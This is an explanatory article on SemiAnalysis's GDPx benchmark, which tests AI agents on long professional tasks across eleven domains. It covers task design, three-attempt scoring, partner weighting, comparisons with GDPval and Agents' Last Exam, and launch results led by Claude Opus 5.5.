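# GDPx: SemiAnalysis's benchmark of AI agents on high-value professional work

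## What is GDPx?

GDPx is a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, made up of 206 long tasks from eleven fields of expert work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers computer chips and AI, released version 1.0 on 2 November 2026. In the launch post, *GDPx*, Max Kan, Andrew Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) aim to make it the world's best measure of "general agentic capabilities", meaning how well a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, files and software. The name recalls GDPval, a test of knowledge work that OpenAI released in September 2025 and that AI companies still cite when they announce new models. Kan, Megalaa and Patel think GDPval is out of date and want GDPx to replace it.

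SemiAnalysis's benchmark website, *GDPx*, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the top scorer at launch with 12.0%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Newer models had passed all three by 26 November, when *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3%.

### Testing an agent

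A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Because every model faces the same problems, people can use the scores to compare models and track progress from one release to the next.

Many older benchmarks for language models are sets of exam questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers several of them, including the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The model receives a question with a list of possible answers, and a short program uses a text pattern to find the chosen letter in the reply and checks it against the answer key. When the answer is free text, a second language model can judge whether it matches the reference answer. Either way, the model replies once and gets one mark. Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy evaluations, and much of its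 current list tests models by having them do a piece of work.

In an agent test, the tester gives a model instructions for a job and a computer with the files and programs the job requires. The model opens a file or runs a command, reads the output, chooses the next step, and continues until it submits a result or reaches a limit. One complete run is an attempt, and its full record is a rollout. *APEX Benchmarks*, from Mercor, a company that builds tests with professionals, includes a typical example in which agents must use Google's office software to complete tasks that would take several hours, drawn from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting.

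Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, described 393 sessions shared by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had about 142,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 444 of output. So at a typical step the model reads roughly a book's worth of text, much of it the history of its work so far, and writes a few lines.

The score therefore measures more than knowledge. A model that knows every relevant fact can still fail because it misread a file early and based the rest of its work on the mistake, or because it stopped before the work was done. The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and limits during a test. The same model may well score differently in another harness, which is much less of a worry when the whole test is one question and one reply.

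Agent tests are also expensive, which helps keep them smaller than question-and-answer tests, which can have thousands of items. A single GDPx task cost about $51 with Claude Opus 5.5, according to HelenTech's Japanese news report *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位。1 タスクあたりのコストは 16 ドル強*. At that price, running all 206 tasks once costs around $10,000.

### The firm behind it

SemiAnalysis sells a newsletter and data on the semiconductor and AI industries. Its earlier benchmarks tested hardware. For example, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), introduced in August 2026, replays recorded coding-agent sessions to compare how well different chips handle the load. GDPx compares the AI models themselves.

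SemiAnalysis has also published opinions about the companies it now ranks. Earlier in 2026, it ran a newsletter predicting the demise of Google's Gemini models. After Gemini 4 Carbon and its successor did well, Kan and colleagues wrote in November that the prediction was wrong.

SemiAnalysis wrote the tasks with 14 data partners, specialist companies that each contributed tasks in their own field. GDPx calls these fields "domains". Chip design has three partners, materials science has two, and every other domain has one.

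| Domain | The field in plain words | Data partners |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Designing integrated circuits | Aria, Arcverex, Ergodex |
| Cybersecurity | Finding and closing weaknesses in computer systems | Arithmetic |
| Biology | Research on living systems | LatchBio |
| Finance | Analysing companies, deals and investments | Living Context |
| Legal | The work of lawyers | Chakra |
| Quant trading | Trading on the basis of mathematical models | Third Moment |
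| Recursive self-improvement (RSI) | AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems | Extrapolate |
| Hardware design | Designing physical devices | Beautiful Machines |
| Materials science | Studying and developing materials | ValenceForge, Emulated |
| Alignment | Making AI systems act as people intend | Fleet |
| Software engineering | Writing and maintaining programs | Datacurve |

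SemiAnalysis deliberately picked fields in which it expects frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, to earn the most money. It left out others, such as government and real estate. The benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven domains, an average of about 19 per domain.

### How to read the 12%

A GDPx score is the average of a model's eleven domain scores, with each domain counting equally, and some domains give partial credit for unfinished work. The top score at launch, 12% for Opus 5.5, is therefore not the share of tasks it completed. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, from the Turkish technology site Tamindir, wrongly reports that Opus 5.5 managed only 12% of the tasks, which would be about 25 out of 206.

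A model's average score across domains can be far from the share of tasks it completes. Suppose a benchmark has two domains. The first has 30 tasks and gives credit only for complete solutions. A model solves three and scores 10%. The second has 10 tasks and gives credit in proportion to how much of each task is right. The model gets 30% of each task right, finishes none, and scores 30%. Its average over the two domains is 20%, but it has completed only 3 of the 40 tasks, or 7.5%. With other numbers, the share completed could be higher than the average.

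Scores also differ widely between domains. Kan and colleagues reported that virtually every model scored exactly 0 in finance and law at launch. If that includes Opus 5.5, it must have averaged about 14.7% in the other nine domains to score 12.0% overall. The overall score may therefore not describe the model's performance in any single domain.

GDPx's tasks are hard on purpose, so the 12% score isn't an estimate of how much professional work AI can do either. In explaining why a successor to GDPval had taken so long, Kan and colleagues discussed how much expertise it takes to write a finance or cybersecurity task that the best models solve less than 20% of the time and that is hard for the right reasons. A test built to that target will produce low scores almost regardless of the state of the technology. Mercor reports that Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% (±4.9 points) on APEX-Agents, the test of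 banking, law and consulting tasks mentioned above. The two tests cover different fields and are marked differently, so their scores can't be converted into each other. But both use long professional tasks, and the gap of about 60 points for the same model probably has a lot to do with how hard the test-makers chose to make them.

SemiAnalysis sees the low scores as GDPx's main appeal. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum, so it can no longer separate them. The firm considers Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, saturated. Kan and colleagues argue that the top model often starts above 50% on other benchmarks, whereas GDPx's starting top score of 12% leaves plenty of room to tell later models apart. This is a sound reason for making a test hard, but only if the low scores come from differences in ability. A faulty task that no model can solve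 also lowers the scores, but it provides no information about the models' abilities.

### The companies and their models

The website covered 20 models before the releases of late November. Most of them belong to a few families, whose names come up again and again in the results:

- Anthropic makes Claude. Opus 5.5 won at launch, and Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also took part. Fable 5.2 came later in November.
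- OpenAI makes the GPT models. The launch ranking had GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, GPT 6.1 Sol and GPT 6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader at the end of November, is a newer model than the GPT-6 Astra that came third at launch.
- Google makes Gemini, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at launch and Gemini 4 Neon afterwards.
- Meta makes Muse. Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full are separate entries, and the second had no public price. A third entry is Muse Spark Open.
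- Several Chinese companies are known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The entries from China are DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

That leaves Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and a model named Inkling.

Most people could not use the second-place model, Gemini 4 Carbon, when the ranking came out. Google had announced it on 28 October but at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. It opened the model to paying users and developers on 10 November (Franzen, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, 2026). For the first week or so, outsiders had little chance to check Carbon's score against their own experience. Kan and colleagues had written that they were curious what people would make of the model once they could try it.

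### Reception

Google had just come second in GDPx when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, praised the benchmark for its headroom, the gap between the best score and a perfect one.

Part of the press treated the launch as news about Google. The Brazilian site TecStudio ran the headline that Carbon had narrowly lost to Claude but won on cost, and its article, *Gemini 4 Carbon perde por pouco para Claude em benchmark* (2026), put the price at $16 per task, against $51 for Opus 5.5. HelenTech led with the same two facts, but also reported that GPT-6 Astra moves up to first place when cybersecurity, biology and alignment are excluded. Safety filters sometimes block a model's work in those three domains.

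Headlines elsewhere focused on the 12% score. Tamindir's announced that the best AI agent could not get past 12% in a new test, and in France, Le Fil IA's *Aucun agent IA ne dépasse 12 % sur le nouveau benchmark* (2026) made the same point about all agents. Le Fil IA is a news service written by AI agents, and it based the article on a report by the technology site The Decoder. The article concluded that even the best models fail in the vast majority of cases on realistic assignments, and that the result should calm talk of skilled jobs being automated soon. The score is not enough to support those conclusions, given how SemiAnalysis chose and marked the tasks. The article also reported two criticisms from observers that affect the ranking: each domain has few tasks, and the test conditions were not the same for every model.

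## Why does GDPx test eleven chosen domains and not the whole economy?

SemiAnalysis expects frontier models to earn most of their money in a small part of the economy, so it tests them there. The argument of Kan and colleagues, made at launch and again in late November, runs roughly like this:

1. The first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mostly from sectors where companies get a high return on the most capable models. It won't spread evenly across the economy.
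2. Many tasks aren't worth the price of the best model. Kan and colleagues think this is already true of Fable 5.2 and will be truer of its successors.
3. Anyone who wants to track the progress of frontier models should therefore test them in the sectors where they will matter most.

SemiAnalysis concludes that it is a mistake to build a general benchmark from each sector's share of GDP or from the US government's list of occupations, so GDPx leaves out insurance, government and real estate.

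A customer can usually choose between the best model and a cheaper one, so the best model is worth buying only if its extra successes justify its extra cost. Suppose the best model costs $50 per task and a cheaper one costs $2, and the best model raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%. The customer pays an extra $48 for an extra 20 percentage points, so a success must be worth more than $240. If the cheaper model already succeeds 99% of the time, the same $48 buys at most one percentage point, and a success would have to be worth at least $4,800. The best models are therefore worth their price on tasks that are both valuable and hard for cheaper models, which is also a reason for GDPx to combine lucrative fields with very difficult tasks.

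### GDPval and the size of sectors

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) took the approach that SemiAnalysis rejects. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and in each sector looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An AI model classified each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. The resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

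Total wages are pay multiplied by the number of workers, so a common job can rank above a better-paid one. The list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes lawyers, software developers, mechanical engineers and financial analysts, who all have a close counterpart in GDPx. It also includes concierges, rental clerks, recreation workers and order clerks, but not chip designers, biologists or security specialists. GDP determines which sectors are included but not how they are weighted. Each occupation has 30 tasks, 1,320 in all, so concierges count as much as lawyers.

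Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average and ends in a deliverable such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or an engineering drawing. Other experts in the same occupation graded the model's deliverable by comparing it with a human's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the launch test on a public subset of 220 tasks. Experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the human ones.

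Each of these comparisons took an expert more than an hour on average. Artificial Analysis runs a cheaper derivative, GDPval-AA, in which AI models judge pairs of deliverables from different AI models. The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's rating depends on whom it beats. When Artificial Analysis added the test to its main index, GPT-5.2 led with 1,428 points, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The current version uses a panel of judges and fixes the rating of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, so old and new ratings aren't comparable. The ratings also can't be converted into a percentage like the original 47.6%, because they show how a model compares with other models but not with a professional.

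Kan and colleagues also object to GDPval's age. They argue that agents were barely a thing in September 2025, that this shaped the tasks, and that the test is now "woefully inadequate" for frontier models. This exaggerates how new agents were. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) includes more than a dozen agent benchmarks from 2024 or earlier. But agents did become far more widely used soon after GDPval came out. Quilici and colleagues found that long agent sessions began to grow rapidly in November 2025.

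The objection is stronger against the design of the tasks. In GDPval, the prompt and its attached files contain everything the model needs, and the model submits its work once. It never has to find out what a client wants, revise a draft after feedback, or work with a company's own software. Patwardhan and colleagues listed most of these limits themselves, and OpenAI said it planned more interactive versions.

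GDPval-AA fixes part of the problem by having the model work as an agent in an isolated computer for up to 250 turns, but it uses the same 220 tasks. Artificial Analysis no longer counts it towards its main index. The heaviest knowledge-work test in that index is now AA-Briefcase, which simulates multi-week projects with thousands of files.

AI companies haven't moved on from GDPval to the same extent. Kan and colleagues call GDPval and its derivatives the most popular general-purpose benchmark on major release pages, and link to the pages for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6. Companies may keep using it partly because an older test lets them compare a new model with many earlier ones.

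### Agents' Last Exam and the list of occupations

SemiAnalysis's other target is *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) also used the government's occupational taxonomy, but they explicitly declined to pick industries by economic ranking. They grouped occupations that use software in similar ways and dropped sectors whose core work isn't digital, which left 55 subfields in 13 industries. They aimed for broad coverage. By their count, GDPval covers only 16 of the 55 subfields, and 16 major earlier benchmarks together miss 13.

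Professionals submitted finished projects that had typically taken them days or weeks. Engineers turned these into tasks that an agent can attempt on a virtual machine, and a committee of experts checks the reference answers before a task enters the benchmark. The collection has 1,490 tasks, including 323 still waiting for that check. Only 150 are public, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the test.

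Scripts do most of the grading by comparing the agent's files with an expert's. Often the script first checks a required condition, such as that a machine tool's cutting path causes no collision. The task scores zero if the condition fails; otherwise the script measures how good the result is. AI judges grade a minority of tasks, mainly those with visual output such as video, by answering narrow yes-or-no questions.

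The best setup, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. On the hardest of three tiers, which has 38 tasks, no setup passed more than one (2.6%). These results are from June 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the newest models tested. Current models would probably do better, at least on the two easier tiers.

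The scores by field fit poorly with SemiAnalysis's argument. Sun and colleagues averaged the partial scores of two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, across several harnesses. Both got roughly 50–55% in business and legal work but less than 25% in education, their worst field, which GDPx doesn't test. On GDPx, by contrast, almost every model scored zero in finance and law at launch. Part of that gap comes from partial credit, and part presumably comes from which tasks the test-makers picked within each field, so the choice of field affects scores less than it seems to.

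### How well does the revenue argument hold up?

The claim about the first trillion dollars is a forecast, which Kan and colleagues present as a belief. Quilici and colleagues offer some support for it, reporting that OpenAI's enterprise spending on agents overtook its ChatGPT spending in April 2026. This suggests that spending is shifting toward agents, but the figure also comes from SemiAnalysis. It is broken down by product, not by the customer's industry, so it doesn't support the idea that the money will come from materials science rather than insurance.

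Revenue also depends on volume. A routine insurance claim may be worth very little to an AI company, but there are a great many of them. Yiyou Sun, who led the work on Agents' Last Exam, argued in The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* that the key factor is the nature of the work, not the industry. Sun expects repetitive, well-defined work to be disrupted first, because it produces data that is easy to collect, check and train on. Both forecasts could come true if cheap models automate a lot of routine work for little revenue per task. SemiAnalysis would mainly need to show that this revenue is still small in total, and the spending figure from April doesn't settle that.

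SemiAnalysis may not need the forecast, though. GDPx is meant to tell the best models apart, and cheap, routine work mostly won't do that. This is a good reason to test frontier models where their extra ability is worth paying for, but it doesn't explain the choice of these eleven fields. Some insurance work, for example, is surely difficult and valuable too.

The forecast may also partly fulfil itself. Sun and colleagues argue that benchmarks steer AI development, because progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a widely used test with checkable answers. If GDPx became as influential as SemiAnalysis hopes, AI companies would have more reason to improve their models in its eleven domains and less reason to improve them at government work. Revenue might then grow faster in the eleven domains partly because GDPx tests them.

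Wang and colleagues matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations and found that computing and mathematics dominate, although these fields account for only 7.6% of employment. Management, law, and architecture and engineering are also mostly digital, but they made up 1.4%, 0.3% and 0.7% of the benchmark examples. GDPx helps fill the gaps in law and engineering with its legal domain and its chip and hardware design domains. It has no management domain, although Wang and colleagues single out management as economically valuable work that benchmarks neglect. Four of its eleven domains (software engineering, cybersecurity, RSI and alignment) are largely computing work.

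Wang and colleagues think much of the imbalance exists because developers favour fields where tasks are easy to specify and answers are easy to check. Convenience may also have shaped GDPx. Its makers credit recent progress in specialised benchmarks to startups that build practice environments for training AI models, and each GDPx domain needed at least one partner able to write its tasks. Fields without such a company would have been harder to include, even if they were valuable.

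Alignment, RSI and materials science fit the revenue criterion poorly. Companies already pay for software engineering, and traders and chip designers have obvious reasons to pay for a better model. The main users of alignment research, by contrast, are the AI companies themselves. It may bring them revenue indirectly by making their products safer and easier to sell, and much the same is true of RSI. Materials science could be extremely valuable, but a new material usually has to get through laboratory tests and manufacturing before it earns anything. All three domains make more sense if the criterion is broad impact. Kan and colleagues begin with revenue but end with the domains where frontier models will be "most impactful".

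The equal weights are harder to reconcile with the argument. Each domain counts for one eleventh of the GDPx score, however much revenue it might bring in. Suppose software engineering will generate half of the revenue from the eleven domains and the other ten will generate 5% each. Model A scores 30% in software engineering and 10% in every other domain, while Model B scores 10% in software engineering and 15% in every other domain. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, at 14.5% to A's 11.8%. With weights proportional to revenue, A scores higher, at 20% to B's 12.5%.

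Because the domains have equal weights, expected revenue determines which ones are included but not how much each one counts toward the score. This could matter in practice, because Kan and colleagues describe GPT-6.2 Astra, the overall leader in late November, as bad at software engineering. Equal weights are still defensible when nobody knows the right ones, and they are at least transparent.

### Who can use which benchmark?

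An employer will usually get more from a broad benchmark, because it is more likely to include the employer's kind of work. Another advantage of GDPval is that the original test, unlike GDPval-AA, compares the AI's work directly with a professional's deliverable. But a chip design firm would probably find GDPx's chip design results more useful than any overall score.

None of these tests can replace a trial on the employer's own tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

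An investor who wants to know which company has the best model for expensive, difficult work should look at GDPx first, preferably at the scores for each domain. But GDPx won't help them check whether the revenue forecast is right. If models suddenly became very good at insurance or property management, GDPx scores wouldn't change, and an investor who relied on them could miss a large market. Agents' Last Exam is better suited to detecting that kind of change, provided somebody keeps running it on new models.

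The domains a safety researcher needs tested depend on the risk. GDPx covers AI research, cybersecurity and biology, where a very capable model could do the most damage, and GDPval has no occupation devoted to any of them. But someone studying job losses needs a test that includes clerks and administrators. Sun and colleagues hope their benchmark will give early warning of such losses, particularly in entry-level graduate jobs.

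## How are the tasks built, run and scored?

Each GDPx task starts as a draft by a data partner working in its own field. SemiAnalysis then revises the draft with the partner and does the final quality check. Each model attempts the task three times, and a grader marks each attempt. SemiAnalysis averages the marks in several stages to get the GDPx score.

As a made-up example, a chip-design partner might draft a task that gives the agent the code for a small circuit, a program that simulates the circuit, and another that estimates its speed, size on the chip and power use. The agent has to make the circuit 20% faster without changing its results or increasing its size or power use more than slightly. It then submits the revised code.

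### Making a task hard for the right reasons

It takes expertise to write a task that is hard for the right reasons and that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. Kan and colleagues say that many popular benchmarks are hard because their tasks are "downright unfair".

The chip task could be hard because the engineering itself is difficult. A common way to speed up a circuit is to split its slowest calculation over two clock cycles. The result then arrives one cycle later, so the engineer has to adjust every part of the circuit that depends on it. An agent that overlooks one of these parts breaks the circuit, as a careless engineer would. Faulty grading could also make the task hard. For example, the grader might measure the circuit's size with different settings from the ones the agent received, so that correct solutions fail.

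Models might solve either version 5% of the time, so a low success rate doesn't show that a task is good. Someone has to check why the attempts failed and confirm that a correct solution passes.

A reviewer can do part of this without much knowledge of the field. They can run the grader on the partner's own solution, check that all the files open, and read failed rollouts for signs of broken software. It's much harder for an outsider to notice that the partner's solution is wrong, or that the grader rejects a second solution that a specialist would accept. SemiAnalysis covers chips and AI, so it is presumably better placed to question a chip-design task than a legal or biological one. In the nine domains with a single partner, one company's view of the field shapes the whole domain.

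Choosing tasks by difficulty can also bias the comparison between models. For example, two equally good models, A and B, might each solve 30 of 100 draft tasks, including 15 that both solve. If the test-maker keeps only the 70 tasks that A failed, A scores zero and B scores 15 out of 70, or 21%. Using several models to choose the tasks reduces this bias, but models that had no part in the selection still have an advantage.

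If SemiAnalysis chose tasks partly because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra failed them, Opus 5.5 came first at launch despite a disadvantage. Later models wouldn't have this disadvantage, which could explain a little of the rise from 12.0% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 19.3%. It probably isn't the main explanation, because Gemini 4 Neon is also a later model and Kan and colleagues gave it only 10.1% in late November.

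The 20% target applies to individual tasks, so models can still score above 20% across a domain if some tasks turn out easier than intended or give partial credit. The scale on Kan and colleagues' website chart of domain scores goes up to 40%, which suggests that some models scored well above 20% in at least one domain.

Three attempts are also too few to tell whether a particular task meets the target. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in three attempts about 49% of the time, giving it a measured success rate of at least 33%. SemiAnalysis would need to run many more attempts per task or judge the difficulty of a group of tasks together.

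Kan and colleagues are already recruiting people to work on a second version of GDPx. New tasks would let them restore the benchmark's difficulty as models improve, but scores from the two versions wouldn't be directly comparable.

### Running an attempt

The harness determines what the agent can do during an attempt. In the chip task, it would pass the agent's commands to the simulator, return the output, and end the attempt when the agent submits its code or reaches a limit.

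The kind of limit can favour some models over others. If each simulation takes 20 minutes and the limit is three hours, the agent can run at most nine simulations, and a model that spends a long time reasoning between them will run fewer. A limit on tokens would instead disadvantage models that write a lot, and a limit on spending would disadvantage expensive models. Generous limits make these differences matter less, but the test then costs more to run.

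Most frontier models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much they reason before acting. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists different settings of the same model separately. On GDP.pdf, Surge AI's test of reasoning about professional documents, Gemini 4 Neon scores 33.4% on the high setting and 32.8% on medium. The setting makes little difference there, but it could matter more in a long agent task, where one early mistake can ruin hours of work. The GDPx leaderboard has one entry per model and doesn't include the setting in the name, so readers can't tell from the ranking alone whether another setting would have done better, or almost as well for less money.

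Kan and colleagues chart each model's average cost per task and its number of output tokens, the units of text it writes. If one model costs ten times as much as another but writes about the same amount, the main reason is probably its higher price per token. Output tokens don't explain the whole cost, though, because the text an agent reads also costs money.

The website also has a section for rollouts. A score of zero looks the same whether the agent misunderstood the task, ran out of time or was blocked by a safety classifier, and a rollout can show which of these happened. Specialists outside SemiAnalysis can also use rollouts to spot unfair tasks, because there are often signs of a faulty task, such as several different models submitting the same answer and failing.

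### Binary and partial grading

Binary grading gives full credit if the agent meets every requirement of a task, and none otherwise. Partial grading gives credit in proportion to how much of the task the agent did correctly. The chip task has four requirements: the same results, higher speed, limited size and limited power use. An agent that meets all of them except the power limit gets 0 under binary grading and, if the requirements have equal weight, 0.75 under partial grading.

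GDPx uses binary grading by default for finance and law, according to Kan and colleagues' November post. They single out these two domains, which implies that at least most of the others give partial credit. For an alternative ranking, they switched finance and law to partial grading to get "more signal" from them.

An agent's score can depend heavily on whether it counts tests passed or assignments completed. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. Each of its 101 assignments involves 26 simulated colleagues, who each know some of the requirements and sometimes contradict one another. The top performers, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change fixes the reported bug, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

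A gap like this is normal when a task has several requirements. If an agent has a 63% chance of meeting each of six requirements, and the chances are independent, it will meet all six only about 6% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because an agent that understands an assignment well tends to get many parts of it right. This makes the chance of complete success higher than 6%, but still well below 63%.

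Binary grading can still produce scores well above zero. Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% on GDP.pdf, where Artificial Analysis counts an attempt only if it meets every criterion.

The best argument for binary grading is that much professional work is useless until it is completely right. A chip that gives wrong results has no value, however little power it uses. A client who signs a contract with one serious mistake may be worse off than with no contract.

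Partial credit makes it easier to tell weak models apart, but it can reward an agent for doing nothing. In the chip task, an agent that submits the original circuit unchanged meets three of the four requirements and gets 0.75, the same score as an agent that made the circuit faster but narrowly exceeded the power limit. A test-maker can prevent this by giving credit only for improvements over the starting point, or by giving no credit to agents that fail certain requirements. A partial score of 30% is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the grader awards points.

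Scores also include tasks that a model doesn't properly attempt. Kan and colleagues' main ranking penalises models for refusing tasks on safety grounds, though they think this feels unfair when the aim is to measure intelligence. Their other ranking leaves out the three domains where models refuse most often.

### From three marks to one score

SemiAnalysis combines the marks in four steps, each of which is a plain average:

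1. For each task, average the marks of the three attempts.
2. For each data partner, average the results of all its tasks.
3. For each domain, average the results of its partners.
4. Average the eleven domain scores.

As a formula:

$$\text{GDPx score} = \frac{100}{11}\sum_{d=1}^{11}\frac{1}{P_d}\sum_{p=1}^{P_d}\frac{1}{N_{dp}}\sum_{t=1}^{N_{dp}}\frac{g_{1}+g_{2}+g_{3}}{3}$$

Here $P_d$ is the number of partners in domain $d$, $N_{dp}$ is the number of tasks from partner $p$ in that domain, and $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are the marks, each between 0 and 1, for the three attempts at task $t$.

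If a domain had one partner and 20 tasks, a model that solved one task on one of its three attempts and failed everything else would have a GDPx score of 100 / (11 × 20 × 3), or about 0.15%. If it solved that task on all three attempts, its score would be about 0.45%.

Now suppose a chip-design partner has ten tasks. Chip design has three partners, so solving one of these tasks every time adds 100 / (11 × 3 × 10), or about 0.30 points. The value of a task therefore depends on how many tasks its partner contributed and how many partners share the domain. A partner's share of the total score depends only on the number of partners in its domain:

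| Domain | Data partners | Share of the GDPx score per partner |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Aria, Arcverex, Ergodex | 1/33 (3.0%) |
| Materials science | ValenceForge, Emulated | 1/22 (4.5%) |
| Each of the other nine | Arithmetic, LatchBio, Living Context, Chakra, Third Moment, Extrapolate, Beautiful Machines, Fleet or Datacurve | 1/11 (9.1%) |

A mistake in all of Datacurve's software engineering tasks would affect three times as much of the score as a mistake in all of Aria's chip-design tasks. Any conflict of interest would also matter more for a partner whose tasks make up more of the score.

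Averaging by partner can also produce a domain score that differs from the share of tasks solved. Suppose the three chip-design partners had contributed 5, 5 and 20 tasks, and a model always solved two of the first partner's tasks and nothing else. The partner results would be 40%, 0% and 0%, for a domain score of 13.3%, although the model solved 2 of the 30 tasks, or 6.7%. But averaging this way prevents a partner from dominating a domain just by writing more tasks.

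Fixed weights for groups of tests are common. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, for example, combines nine evaluations in four categories that each count for 25%. Its categories are much broader than GDPx's domains. All of science is one category in the index, while biology and materials science are separate domains in GDPx and each count for one eleventh of the score.

A domain's influence on the ranking depends on both its weight and how far apart the models score in it. If a domain has a weight of 9% and scores range from 0% to 2%, it can add at most 0.18 points to the gap between two models' overall scores. If scores range from 5% to 35%, it can add up to 2.7 points. Finance and law have a combined weight of 18%, but they barely affected the order of the models at launch because nearly every model scored zero in both.

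Under this formula, a few successful attempts can account for a small difference between models. At launch, Kan and colleagues scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 8.5% and GPT 6.1 Sol at 8.4%. In the hypothetical 20-task domain with binary grading, one more successful attempt would raise a model's score by more than this gap. Opus 5.5's lead of 1.1 points over Gemini 4 Carbon would equal about seven more successful attempts in that domain, or two to three more tasks solved every time.

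When SemiAnalysis leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, each of the remaining eight domains counts for 12.5% instead of 9.1%. A model's score can then change even though its attempts haven't, so scores from the two rankings aren't comparable. At launch, the alternative ranking only left out these three domains, but in November Kan and colleagues also switched finance and law to partial grading. If a model moves up in the November version, the overall ranking doesn't show which of the two changes was responsible.

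### Why the average and not the best attempt?

Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. This produces much higher scores, especially on hard tasks. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is $1-(1-p)^3$:

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected average of three | At least one success | Three successes |
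|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Averaging the attempts lets people compare results with different numbers of attempts, because a model's expected score doesn't depend on the number. If SemiAnalysis had made ten attempts per task, luck would simply have affected the scores less. A score for the best attempt would keep rising with more attempts.

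Two models with the same average score can differ in how many tasks they solve at least once. Suppose two models attempt each of ten tasks three times. Model A solves two tasks every time and never solves the others, while model B solves six tasks once each and never solves the other four. Both average 20%, but if only the best attempt at each task counts, A still scores 20% and B scores 60%.

Which model is more useful depends on how easily the user can recognise a good result. A chip designer could run B three times on the same problem, simulate all three circuits and keep the one that works. Someone who needs legal advice usually has no such test and would have to pay a lawyer to read all three answers, which may cost more than the AI did. For them, the average is closer to what they can expect from the model, and A also has the advantage of being more predictable.

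Repeated attempts are also expensive. If the $51 per task for Opus 5.5 covers one attempt, three attempts at all 206 tasks cost about $31,500 for that model alone. The same money would cover one attempt at each of 618 tasks, which would usually give a more precise estimate of a model's general ability. But someone would have to write the other 412 tasks, and good tasks are scarce.

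## How did the models do in engineering, materials, trading and software?

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, GPT-6 Astra led in materials science, and Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly led in software engineering. The table combines the overall scores from the GDPx website with the domain winners named in the launch post.

| Model | Company | GDPx score at launch (%) | Domains led |
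|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 12.0 | Chip design, hardware design, quant trading |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10.9 | Software engineering, biology |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.6 | Materials science, RSI |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 9.0 | Cybersecurity |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 8.5 | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 8.4 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 8.2 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 7.3 | |
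| Muse Wonder | Meta | 6.8 | |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4 | |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 5.1 | |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 3.9 | |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 2.7 | |

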